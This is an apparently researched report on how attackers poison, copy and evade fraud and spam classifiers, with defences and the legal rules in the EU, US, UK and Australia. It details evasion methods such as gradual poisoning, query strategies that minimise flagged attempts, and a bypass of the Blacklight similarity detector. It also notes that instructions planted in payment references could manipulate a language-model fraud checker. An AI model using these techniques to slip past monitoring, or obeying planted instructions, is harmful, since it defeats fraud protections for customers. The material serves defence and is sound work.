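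A thief with full knowledge of the bank's system went undetected and stole up to €1 million from 30 victims. When the thief had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected between 55% and 91% of the attacks, but the thief still stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the model and strategy. These sums include what the thief would have stolen by imitation alone, before the bank first retrained.

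Attackers can also poison a model gradually, so that there is no sudden change to notice. Huang, Joseph and colleagues call this "boiling frog" poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), which shares its title with the NIST guide. Their attacker added misleading traffic to a network and increased it on schedules ranging from 1% to 15% a week. The faster schedules greatly weakened the detector within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were stealthier. At 5% a week, the extra traffic grows by about 165% over 20 weeks, although no week looks very different from the one before.

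### Limiting what poisoned data can do

The most direct defence is to limit how much any account can contribute. Suppose 100,000 honest users each file one "not spam" report, while a spammer's 500 accounts file 1,000 each. The spammer supplies 83% of the reports. If the provider counts at most five per account, the spammer's share falls to 2.4%. To get back to 83%, the spammer would need 100,000 accounts, which at $4 each would cost $400,000 instead of $2,000. Bursztein recommends either capping reports in this way or giving less weight to each further report from the same user, and warns against letting a small group of internet addresses dominate the data.

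A firm can also test a retrained model before using it, on a trusted set of cases that people have labelled carefully and outsiders can't influence. It should reject any model that does badly on them. The set must be large enough to detect small changes in error rates. If the false positive rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the model would wrongly flag about two of 1,000 honest messages instead of one, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 messages, the rise from about 100 to 200 would be unmistakable. The firm can also run the old and new models on the same live traffic, without acting on the new one's decisions, to look for changes that the trusted set doesn't cover. To catch slow poisoning, it should compare the new model with a much older one as well as last week's.

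Nelson and colleagues tested individual messages in a similar way. They trained small filters with and without each message and discarded any message that reduced accuracy too much. In a preliminary test, this caught every email stuffed with dictionary words and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the selective attack, because that attack affects the filtering of a future message that was not in the test data.

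Looking for unusual data doesn't help much against the bank thief either, because the thief designs payments to look normal. Paladini and colleagues instead adapted adversarial training. They took random honest payments and changed details such as the recipient's account and the internet address, but not the amount or time. They then took the altered payments that the bank's model accepted, labelled them as fraud and retrained the model with them.

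This cut the average amount stolen by 32% to 96% against thieves with limited knowledge, and in some settings it stopped the thefts completely. Against a thief who knew everything, including the defence, the reduction was 18% to 84%. The exception was a system that learns from analysts' verdicts, which improved less and sometimes got worse. False positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A bank that wrongly flags 5% of honest payments would instead flag 5.7% to 9.1%, so some banks might prefer to accept part of the fraud.

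Waiting before labelling training data offers protection without changing the model. A bank could wait 60 days before treating an unflagged payment as honest, which gives customers time to spot a theft on their statements. It can use confirmed frauds sooner, but this biases the training data. If a popular new shop opens, the only recent payments to it in the data will be fraudulent, and the model may learn to block the shop. The bank can avoid this by training on frauds and honest payments from the same period, and it can use temporary rules against newer frauds.

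User reports need a similar safeguard. Bursztein advises firms not to penalise anyone based on feedback alone, and to check whether it is authentic and agrees with other evidence. Firms also should not assume that whoever benefits from fake approval paid for it, since attackers sometimes boost innocent people's content to hide their own or to get those people punished.

### Telling an attack from ordinary drift

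Engineers call it drift when customers' habits change without any attack, for example at Christmas or when prices rise. A firm that mistakes an attack for drift may retrain on poisoned data. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may block honest customers.

| What to compare over time | Suggests drift | Suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Features that have changed | Cheap and costly ones alike | Mostly those that are cheap to change |
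| Scores | Movement in both directions | A cluster just below the threshold |
| Sources | Many unrelated customers | A few accounts, devices or domains |
| Timing | Gradual or seasonal | Sudden, or soon after a model update |
| Fraud rate among cases with the same score | Stable | Rising |

None of these signs is conclusive. A sale can cause a sudden rise in honest payments, and some poisoning is deliberately gradual. The last row is probably the most informative. Under a common statistical model of drift, the mix of cases changes but the relationship between features and outcomes does not. Manipulation changes that relationship, as Björkegren and colleagues point out, because a low-risk score no longer means what it did in training.

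To measure this, a firm has to investigate a random sample of the cases it accepted. If 10 of 1,000 payments with scores between 40 and 50 were fraudulent one month and 40 of 1,000 the next, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The firm should then look at the other signs, because a change in the economy can also alter the relationship, as when a recession causes reliable borrowers to default.

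Anomaly detection can reveal an attack that no classifier has been trained to detect. When the price of Bitcoin soared in 2017, criminals began using stolen cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers. Google had not trained a classifier for this, but an existing monitoring system detected it because the computers' pattern of activity over time changed so much.

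### When to retrain and what to keep

The right interval depends on how quickly the model gets worse and how much each retraining costs. Suppose the daily loss from missed fraud grows by d dollars for every day since the last retraining, and each retraining costs R dollars in computing, labelling and checks. With an interval of T days, the average daily cost is:

R/T + dT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2R/d). If retraining costs $10,000 and the daily loss grows by $200 a day, the best interval is ten days, or five days if the loss grows four times as fast. The formula assumes that new training data is correct and available immediately. But retraining every five days achieves little if customers take two months to report fraud, and it may bring poisoned payments into the model sooner. Against a sudden attack, a firm needs quicker measures, such as adding a temporary rule or holding suspicious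 cases while engineers investigate.

Retraining only on recent data can also make a model worse at detecting old attacks. The bank models in the experiment by Paladini and colleagues gave less weight to older payments to keep up with customers' habits. A payment from six months earlier counted 37% as much as a new one, and a payment from a year earlier counted 14% as much. Such weighting keeps a model up to date with honest behaviour, but it discounts old frauds at the same rate, and a thief may return to a method that the model no longer detects.

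A firm can avoid this by giving honest cases less weight as they age while keeping an archive of confirmed attacks at full weight. Li and colleagues keep every earlier attack in the training data, and Björkegren and colleagues note that training on data from all earlier rounds can dampen the cycling in their simulation. As the archive grows, it may fill with near-copies of the same campaign and make the model too quick to flag anything similar. Grouping similar attacks and keeping a few examples from each group limits this, and in the spam experiments grouping also cut the running time with little effect on accuracy. The firm should then test each new model on every group separately. If an archive holds 50 equally large groups and the model stops detecting one of them entirely, average recall falls by only about two percentage points, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

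## Limiting what attackers learn from the system

Retraining helps a firm respond after attackers have found a weakness, but a firm can also make weaknesses slower and more expensive to find by limiting what attackers learn from its system. Every response gives them some information, whether it is a score, a declined payment, a ban or a letter of reasons. One way to compare these responses is to count the bits of information each provides. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

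| Response | What the attacker learns | Most that one response can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A score from 0 to 99 | How far the latest change moved the score | 6.6 bits |
| A payment accepted or declined | Which side of the threshold it fell on | 1 bit |
| An account banned or left alone | Whether the firm objected to anything the account did | 1 bit |
| A letter giving four reasons from a list of 20 | Which features counted against the applicant | 12.2 bits |

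Real responses reveal less than these maximums, because some answers are more likely than others. A letter can contain more information than a score, but a fraudster gets only one letter per application and may wait weeks for it. A ban is hard to learn from because any of the account's recent actions could have caused it.

### How exposed scores let researchers copy a filter

In 2019, researchers at the company Silent Break Security copied Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, the technical lines that most mail programs hide. The researchers collected these scores, trained their own model to imitate them, and used it to learn what improved an email's score. They then wrote malicious emails that got past the live filter. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes the case as an exercise, meaning that researchers rather than criminals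 carried it out. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database of software security flaws, lists versions of the product up to 8 September 2019 as affected.

The five-word filter shows why scores are useful for model extraction. If it returned its scores, a spammer could send five one-word messages and read off all five weights. The earlier seven-query search, which used only pass-or-fail answers, revealed none of them. Rounding the scores to whole numbers would help little, because the spammer would get weights of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −1, which still show that "meeting" and "agenda" are the words to add. A real filter has far more features and may not simply add them up, so an attacker needs many more examples and gets only an approximate copy, but that may be enough to show which changes help a message pass.

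ATLAS recommends returning only what the application needs, for instance by withholding scores or making them less precise. Bursztein gives the same advice about detailed error codes. This makes problems harder for honest users to diagnose, because a mail administrator may need the score to find out why a customer's invoice went to the spam folder. The provider can show scores in a password-protected account instead of in the email, although it then has to check that the account holder isn't a spammer.

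Hiding the scores makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it, since an attacker can also train a copy on the filter's decisions. Some outputs can't be hidden. ATLAS describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, copied commercial translation services using only their public translations, then used the copy to find text that made Google Translate and Systran produce errors. Similarly, a bank has to tell a customer whether a payment went through.

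### Making refusals expensive

Research on evasion usually counts every query equally, but a refused query can cost the attacker an account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore calculate the cost of an attack as:

cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

In tests on an image classifier, existing attack programs did little to avoid being flagged. At least half of each program's queries were flagged. The program that needed the fewest queries used 328, of which 244 were flagged.

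The researchers then designed attacks that make more harmless queries in order to trigger fewer flags. The idea comes from the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using as few eggs as possible. A thief faces a similar problem when looking for the largest payment, up to €1,000, that a bank will accept. Suppose the thief searches in steps of €10 and the bank judges each payment separately.

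| Method | Payments needed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the remaining range each time | 7 | 3 or 4 on average |
| Go up by €10 until the bank refuses | Up to 100 | 1 |
| Go up by €100 until the bank refuses, then by €10 from the last accepted amount | Up to about 20 | 2 |

The new attacks reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, one new attack needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. The original version needed 225, but 172 were flagged. Meta's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. The researchers estimated that under such a rule the new attack would need 12 accounts and the original 25.

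At $4 an account, the new attack would cost $48 and the old one $100, and neither would deter a professional spammer. At $50 an account, they would cost $600 and $1,250. A platform would therefore gain more by making accounts harder to replace than it would lose from this improvement in the attack. Some of the other new attacks are much less practical because they multiplied the number of unflagged queries by 350 or more. A limit on total queries could stop those attacks without affecting ordinary users.

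These tests used images, which an attacker can adjust in tiny steps, so the numbers may not carry over to payments or emails. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest judging a defence by how many flagged queries an attacker needs before succeeding. That measure does carry over, and a firm could add it to its own test reports.

### Slowing down the feedback

A limit of 20 attempts a day would stretch the 311-query attack over 16 days, or force the attacker to use 16 accounts to finish in a day. ATLAS recommends combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas, and watching for attackers who switch between accounts. It also warns that limits may not stop an attack that needs few queries or uses an offline copy of the model. According to Bursztein, widespread rate limiting has helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses. Honest users are most likely to reach a limit if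 they have unusually high volumes, such as a shop during a sale, or share an internet address with many others.

Delaying enforcement makes it harder for attackers to connect a ban with its cause, and it works best when accounts are expensive. Suppose a platform identifies spam accounts every day but bans them only on Mondays. An attacker who halves the range of possible values with each test must wait for one result before choosing the next test, so a seven-step search would take seven weeks. But an attacker with 100 accounts could test 100 values in the same week and get all the results on Monday, which would cost $400 at $4 per account.

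A platform that delays its visible response to scammers must still protect people in the meantime, or the scammers will go on taking money. It could accept a suspicious post but show it to nobody. This harms honest users whom the classifier flags by mistake, because they don't know that their posts are hidden and so have no reason to appeal. Delay is rarely possible at a checkout, since the shop needs to know whether it has been paid.

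A bank can also randomise its threshold. If it always blocks payments that score 75 or more, a thief who has learned to score 74 will always get through. If it picks a new threshold between 70 and 80 for each payment, it will block a score of 74 about 40% of the time. But a thief who can try the same payment three times has a 94% chance of getting it through at least once. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, raise the same objection to random answers, because an attacker might succeed just by sending the same input twice.

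The bank can avoid this by choosing a secret threshold for each card and leaving it unchanged for some time. The thief then can't improve the odds by repeating a payment, and what they learn from one card is less useful for the next. But two honest customers who make equally risky payments may get different answers, and the bank would have no good reason to give the customer it refused.

### Detecting repeated, similar queries

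An attacker who adjusts an input step by step sends a series of very similar queries, which a firm can look for. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries to detect them. A later detector, Blacklight, turns each query into a set of short codes called fingerprints and rejects any query whose fingerprints overlap too much with an earlier query's. It compares queries from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. When Feng and colleagues ran six standard attacks against Blacklight, none succeeded even once.

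They then found a way around it. The new attack first uses rejections to measure how similar the detector allows two queries to be. It then makes each query just different enough to stay within that limit, and replaces any that the detector still rejects. In each of their main tests, which covered three detectors and four datasets, at least one version of the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. The extra queries would have cost about $1 to $18 at commercial image-recognition prices.

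Making Blacklight stricter, by lowering the amount of overlap it tolerated, raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In a small test on film reviews, which is closer to spam filtering, Blacklight cut the success rate of an attack that swaps words for synonyms from 100% to zero, but an adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time. The adapted attack changed a fifth of the words on average, which might make a scam less persuasive.

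The dollar figures leave out the accounts an attacker would lose on a social platform. One version of the attack succeeded 98% of the time using about 1,300 queries. If half of those were flagged and the platform restricted an account after seven violations, the attacker would use up about 93 accounts. Similarity detection can therefore still be worthwhile if it forces attackers to make more queries and each flag carries a heavy penalty.

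Newer detectors look for other signs of an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that uses secret randomness when comparing images, so that an attacker can't easily work out what counts as similar. The detector then checks whether the model's scores depend on one another over time, as they do when each query builds on the last answer. This helps to distinguish an attack from, say, a security camera that sends many similar pictures. The detector caught all the attack sequences in some tests, resisted the attack by Feng and colleagues, and had a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with up to 42% for earlier detectors. A rate of 6% is still high, because if one sequence in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for each attack it caught.

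Most of this evidence comes from images. *MalProtect* (2023) reports better results with malicious software, where attacks evaded its detector at most about 18% of the time and earlier detectors more than 60% of the time in most cases. Similarity is a weaker signal in consumer services because honest people often repeat themselves. A newsletter goes out in thousands of nearly identical copies, and a customer whose card fails will often try again. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare single queries, since legitimate queries can be unexpectedly similar.

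The same approach can reveal some attempts to copy a model. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a copying attack that makes each new query by slightly altering an earlier one. An attacker who collected scores for thousands of unrelated emails, as someone could have done with Proofpoint's headers, would not produce such a series of similar queries.

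### When the law requires an explanation

A firm that hides its scores may still have to explain its decisions. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected loan applicant to the specific main reasons for the rejection. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary on the rule doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can cite "length of employment" without stating how long would have been enough. The rule also generally excludes a refusal to authorise a purchase at the till, so someone who tries to use a stolen card isn't entitled to reasons.

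European data protection law can require firms to explain more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to process her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that a firm could explain how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result.

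Explaining what would have changed a decision helps an honest customer, but it also tells an attacker what they would otherwise have to find out by sending queries. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that an extra €300 of monthly income would have changed its decision. If the lender checks income with employers, a fraudster gains little from this, but if applicants can type in any figure, the fraudster now knows how much to add. A firm that objects to disclosure because of trade secrets has to show the information to a data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. EU countries can also pass laws that restrict access to personal data where this is necessary and proportionate for preventing crime.

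The EU's Digital Services Act normally requires social networks and marketplaces to give a user a statement of reasons when they remove or demote the user's post, or suspend the user's account, for breaking the law or the platform's rules. The statement must include the facts behind the decision and whether the platform used automated means. The platform must provide it by the date the restriction starts, so it generally cannot hide a user's posts without telling them.

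The Act makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform can restrict a spam network without explaining why. But the platform usually relies on a classifier to decide what belongs to a spam network. If the classifier wrongly includes a small business, the business may not get the explanation it needs to challenge the mistake.

### Does secrecy keep fraudsters out?

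In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection That No One in Government*, the fraud specialist Linda Miller argues that agencies should reveal less in denial letters while still respecting applicants' legal rights. A fraud network can submit hundreds of applications, compare the ones that succeed with the ones that fail, and use the denial letters to build a copy of the detector. AI could shorten this work from weeks to hours. An honest applicant gets one letter, but a network that sends 500 applications could collect up to 2,000 reasons for denial, at four per letter.

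Investigators told Miller how criminals test government systems with scripted applications, but the article gives no example of anyone copying a model from denial letters. Miller also has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded TrackLight, which offers AI fraud detection to government agencies (*Testimony of Linda Miller*, 2025). The mechanism is still plausible, because even the ordinary phone owners in the Kenyan experiment got much better at gaming a rule once they knew it.

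The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that the fear of gaming often does not justify secrecy. They ask how closely a feature is tied to what the decision-maker wants to know, how easily people can change it, and whether changing it would lead to a wrong decision. Disclosure does harm only if people can change the feature without changing what it is supposed to measure. The table applies these questions to invented examples.

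| Feature | Can a fraudster change it cheaply? | Likely effect of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications sent at 3 a.m. count as suspicious | Yes | Fraudsters apply at noon |
| Minimum income, which nobody checks | Yes | Fraudsters type in the right figure at the first attempt |
| Record of paying bills on time | No | Some people pay more promptly |
| Age of a bank account | Only by waiting or buying an old one | Fraudsters may buy older accounts |

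The two sides would probably agree about the first row, where secrecy protects a useful signal. In the second row, the feature itself is the problem. Fraudsters can guess that lenders prefer higher incomes and find the minimum by trial and error, so secrecy only delays them. The lender should check the income figure or give it less weight. In the third row, disclosure helps the lender, because people who start paying their bills on time really are better customers.

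Secrecy also harms honest people, who may be most of those a classifier flags, as in the earlier payment example. If a lender rejects someone because of an error in their credit record, they can correct it only if they find out that the record was the reason. Cofone and Strandburg's argument is weaker for organised fraudsters, who can change things that an ordinary applicant can't, for instance by buying old accounts or choosing among stolen identities. The argument also predates AI agents that can fill in thousands of forms.

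A firm can reduce the conflict by limiting how many explanations one fraudster can collect. It can verify an applicant's identity before sending detailed reasons and cap the number of applications per person. Where the law allows, it can name the features that mattered without revealing exact thresholds. The firm can also choose a model whose performance drops less when it is disclosed, like the robust rule in the Kenyan experiment.

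### The UK benefits department's fraud model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to look for possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main welfare payment for people on low incomes. The model refers suspicious requests to staff, who make the final decision. The department has refused to publish details of how the model works, saying that fraudsters could use them to avoid detection.

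In December 2024, the Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis that the campaign group Public Law Project had obtained under freedom of information law. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected for investigation. The department blacked out which groups were worse affected, again saying it wanted to stop fraudsters from gaming the system.

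The argument for secrecy is strongest for the model's exact features and thresholds. If late-night applications raise the score, publishing that fact would probably make it useless as a signal. The argument is weaker for the model's overall accuracy. Publishing how many of the people it flags turn out to be honest would help the public judge whether the model is worth using, without helping anyone disguise a claim.

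The blacked-out group results are harder to judge. Publishing them seems to carry little risk by Cofone and Strandburg's test, because an honest claimant can't become younger or change nationality to avoid an investigation. But a gang with a stock of stolen identities could choose those from the groups that the model flags least. This gives the department a reason to withhold the results, though it applies mainly to identity fraud, which better identity checks could also reduce. Withholding them also leaves honest claimants in the affected groups unable to tell whether the model is treating them unfairly. The department could let an independent body examine the full results, much as the EU court requires when a firm claims a trade secret, and publish that body's conclusions about whether the disparities are justified.

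## What the law asks of firms that run these classifiers

The law can require a firm to run a fraud detector, to make the detector resist manipulation, or to pay when the detector misses a fraud. A bank may owe its customers one of these duties without the others. The duty to make the detector resist manipulation matters most for evasion, but it is the rarest of the three.

| Rules | Run a detector | Make it resist manipulation | Pay when it fails | Status in December 2026 |
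|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Yes | Not explicitly | For some frauds | Awaiting Parliament's final vote |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, but not for detecting financial fraud | No | Duties for credit scoring due in December 2027 |
| US guidance on bank models (SR 26-2) | No | General checks only, not enforceable | No | Issued in April 2026 |
| UK scam reimbursement rules | No | No | Yes, up to £85,000 a claim | In force since October 2024 |
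| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Yes, through "reasonable steps" | Only as part of those steps | If the firm broke its duties | Law since February 2025, applied sector by sector |

### Europe's new payment rules

The Payment Services Regulation will require banks and other payment firms throughout the EU to monitor payments for fraud. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement in November 2025. The Council adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote.

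Most of the rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) calculates that they will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029 if the EU publishes the regulation in the first quarter of 2027.

Under the final compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the payer's bank must check each payment before sending it, and the recipient's bank must check it before releasing the money. If the payer's bank can't show the customer that both checks took place, it must refund the payment. Berryman (2026), in *The monitoring you have to prove*, points out that for a card payment, the bank would need a record of its own assessment, because proof that the customer passed a security challenge would not be enough.

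A bank must suspend a payment when it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. If it lets such a payment through, the customer doesn't bear the loss. But a record that the bank monitored payments doesn't show how easily a scammer could evade the monitoring.

| What happened | Who would normally bear the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief made the payment without the customer's permission | The bank |
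| A caller posing as the customer's bank persuaded them to pay | The bank |
| A fake investment adviser persuaded them to pay, and the monitoring system was down | The bank |
| The same, but the bank had good reason to suspect fraud and let the payment through | The bank |
| The same, but the scammer disguised the payment well enough to get a low score | The customer |

The last three rows describe the same scam, but a system failure costs the bank €5,000 while a successful evasion costs it nothing. The customer could argue that a detector isn't a mechanism to "prevent and detect" fraud, as the regulation requires, if simple tricks can defeat it. The bank must prove that it complied, so a court might agree with the customer. The European Banking Authority must also draft technical requirements for monitoring within a year of the regulation entering into force, and these could include resistance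 to evasion.

Fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area came to €2.5 billion in 2024, and users bore about 85% of the losses, or about €2.1 billion, according to official figures in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026). The new refund right for impersonation covers only cases where a fraudster poses as the consumer's own bank, through channels that appear to belong to it. It does not cover investment scams, romance scams or callers posing as police officers. To get a refund, the consumer must promptly tell the bank and report the fraud to the police, and the bank can refuse if it proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

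### How much suspicion is enough?

The regulation also limits over-blocking. A bank may not refuse a payment that meets the terms of the customer's contract unless it has justified reasons or another law requires a refusal. Under the Council of the EU text, a payment is not suspicious merely because it is unusual. A bank therefore can't justify a refusal with a model that only measures how far a payment departs from the customer's habits. It needs other evidence, such as earlier fraud reports about the recipient's account.

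The text doesn't specify how likely fraud has to be. In the earlier example of a payment processor, 13.8% of alarms were real frauds. If a court decided that a 14% probability was enough to require suspension, a bank that let such payments through would be liable for the frauds among them, but if the court decided it was too low, the bank would be wrong to refuse them. A bank should therefore record the score, why it chose its threshold, and what other evidence it considered.

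The standard is higher for the recipient's bank. It may return a payment that it has good reason to suspect, but is required to only when the reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". Its checks still help against evasion, because a scammer can coach a victim to send an ordinary-looking amount but may find it harder to make the receiving account look normal when strangers keep paying into it and the money leaves within minutes. Banks will also have to share information about users they have justified reasons to suspect, which should make it harder to reuse such an account across several banks.

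### When platforms have to pay

A social network or other hosting service that knew about illegal content and failed to act may have to reimburse a bank that refunded a fraud resulting from that content. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) calls this "conditional recourse" rather than blanket shared liability. A platform owes nothing if its classifier simply misses a scam advert, but it may have to pay if a bank reports the advert and the platform leaves it up.

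This gives a platform a reason to act on reports but little reason to test its classifier against evasion. It is also unclear whether a high fraud score alone counts as knowledge. For example, Meta banned advertisers when their probability of fraud reached 95%, and a court might have to decide what it knew about those just below that threshold.

The platform's liability covers only unauthorised payments and those made to someone posing as the bank. If an advert for a fake investment persuades a customer to send money to a scammer, the bank normally owes no refund under these rules, so it has nothing to recover from the platform.

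The largest platforms will also have to ask advertisers of financial services for proof of authorisation. To apply this rule, a platform has to recognise adverts for financial services, and a scammer could try to evade that classifier too, for instance by advertising a free course that turns into an investment pitch.

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, comes closer to imposing a duty to resist manipulation. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and to consider how deliberate manipulation of their service affects those risks. It doesn't prescribe a test for evasion.

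### The fraud exception in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming specific attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against poisoning, adversarial examples, model evasion and attacks on confidentiality, so a provider that had never considered evasion would struggle to show that it complies.

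But Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts AI systems used to detect financial fraud. Suppose a lender runs two models on each loan application, one to estimate whether the applicant will repay and the other to look for forged documents and stolen identities. Article 15 requires only the first to resist manipulation, although organised criminals have more reason to attack the second.

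The exception makes more sense given that the high-risk list covers uses of AI based on how seriously they could affect people's rights or access to services, not how often criminals attack them. A wrong credit score, for example, can stop someone from borrowing. But a fraud model can also deny honest people access to services, and the exception frees its provider from the Act's high-risk requirements on documentation, human oversight and accuracy as well as security.

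A lender can't avoid the rules just by calling its credit model a fraud model. If it judges creditworthiness with a single score that measures both default risk and fraud risk, the system probably counts as high-risk. A public agency's fraud model may count too, because the high-risk list's separate entry on eligibility for public benefits has no fraud exception. Spam filters and fake-review detectors are not on the list.

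The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, and in 2026 negotiators agreed on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include credit scoring.

Banks' fraud models are subject to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to manage technology risks and test their systems. A bank could include evasion in those tests, but the Act doesn't specifically mention it. A team may test whether intruders can break into the bank's network but never test whether a fraudster can get a payment past the model.

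### American guidance and the switch to a language model

In the United States, the duties to detect fraud and compensate victims come mainly from other laws. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to monitor and report suspicious activity. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes the bank bear most of the loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer if the customer reports it promptly. If a scammer tricks a customer into making the transfer, it generally counts as authorised, so the bank usually owes no refund.

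Separate guidance describes how banks should manage the risk that their models are wrong. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the general guidance of 2011 (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models (SR 21-8) with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

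The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice, in which a bank generally validates a model before first using it, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitors it afterwards. The bank also has people with the knowledge, independence and influence to criticise the model and get it changed. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

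The guidance suggests monitoring how a model performs when products, clients or market conditions change, among other things, but it doesn't mention evasion. A bank could follow it closely and still test its fraud model only on past cases. Comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes would eventually reveal a successful evasion, but only after customers had lost money and reported it.

The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices".

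SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI. If a bank with $100 billion in assets replaced a tree-based fraud model, such as XGBoost, with a language model that reads each payment's details and decides whether to block it, the guidance would not cover the new model.

| | Tree-based model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by SR 26-2 | Yes | No |
| Validation before first use | Normal practice under the guidance | The bank decides what is appropriate |
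| Planted instructions in a payment reference | No effect | Could change the decision |
| Power to act on unsafe practices | Applies | Applies |
| Duty to refund unauthorised transfers | Applies | Applies |

Switching to a language model exposes the bank to prompt injection and takes the model outside the guidance. This changes the bank's legal position less than the table may suggest, because the guidance was never binding, and banks are still expected under it to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for systems it doesn't cover. But a bank that skips validation because of the exclusion would lose a useful check on a model newly exposed to attack. Before letting the language model block payments, the bank could run it alongside the old model, as it would a retrained one, and test whether planted text can manipulate it.

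The guidance is harder to apply to many other systems. If a language model reads customers' messages and passes a risk score to a tree-based model, the tree-based model is still covered, and the guidance treats the quality of its inputs as part of its risk. The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis. A fraud system that combines fixed rules, a tree-based model and a language model could therefore have only one of its three components covered, even though a fraudster will try to get past the whole system.

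The gap may not last. The OCC supervises national banks, and its *Model Risk Management* (2026) said in April that the three agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Refunds in Britain and reasonable steps in Australia

Britain's reimbursement rules specify who pays and leave banks to decide how to detect scams. Since 7 October 2024, a bank must normally refund a consumer who has been tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the bank can deduct up to £100. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. They can refuse if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. The negligence exception does not apply if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.

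Under these rules, a customer who sends £5,000 to a fake investment adviser would normally get at least £4,900 back, however well the scammer disguised the payment. Mondaq's *Payment Services And Payment Systems In 2026* reports that the regulator committed to an independent review of the scheme after 12 months, and Legal 500's *Global Payment Matters* (2026) lists an evaluation among recent UK developments.

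Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires firms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Compliance depends on a firm's efforts as well as the outcome, and fines for serious failures can exceed A$50 million. Parliament passed the law in February 2025, but the duties apply to a sector only after the government designates it. The law is meant to cover banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms first.

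An Australian victim has no automatic right to a refund, but can seek compensation if the firm broke its duties. That depends on whether its precautions were reasonable for a business of its size and type. A bank that had tested its classifier against likely evasions and fixed the weaknesses would have a good defence even if a new trick later got past it. But if hardly any banks run such tests, a bank that doesn't could argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. An industry code that required testing would remove that argument.

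### Prescribing a method or assigning the loss

A rule that prescribes a method is easier to check, because a supervisor can ask for the log of a payment and see whether the bank monitored it. But the supervisor can't tell from the log whether the method works against a new attack, and a written rule can't change as quickly as scammers do. At a webinar hosted by The Paypers, Karl Illing of the consultancy msg for banking warned that a firm could meet the new European requirements without addressing the fraud it faces.

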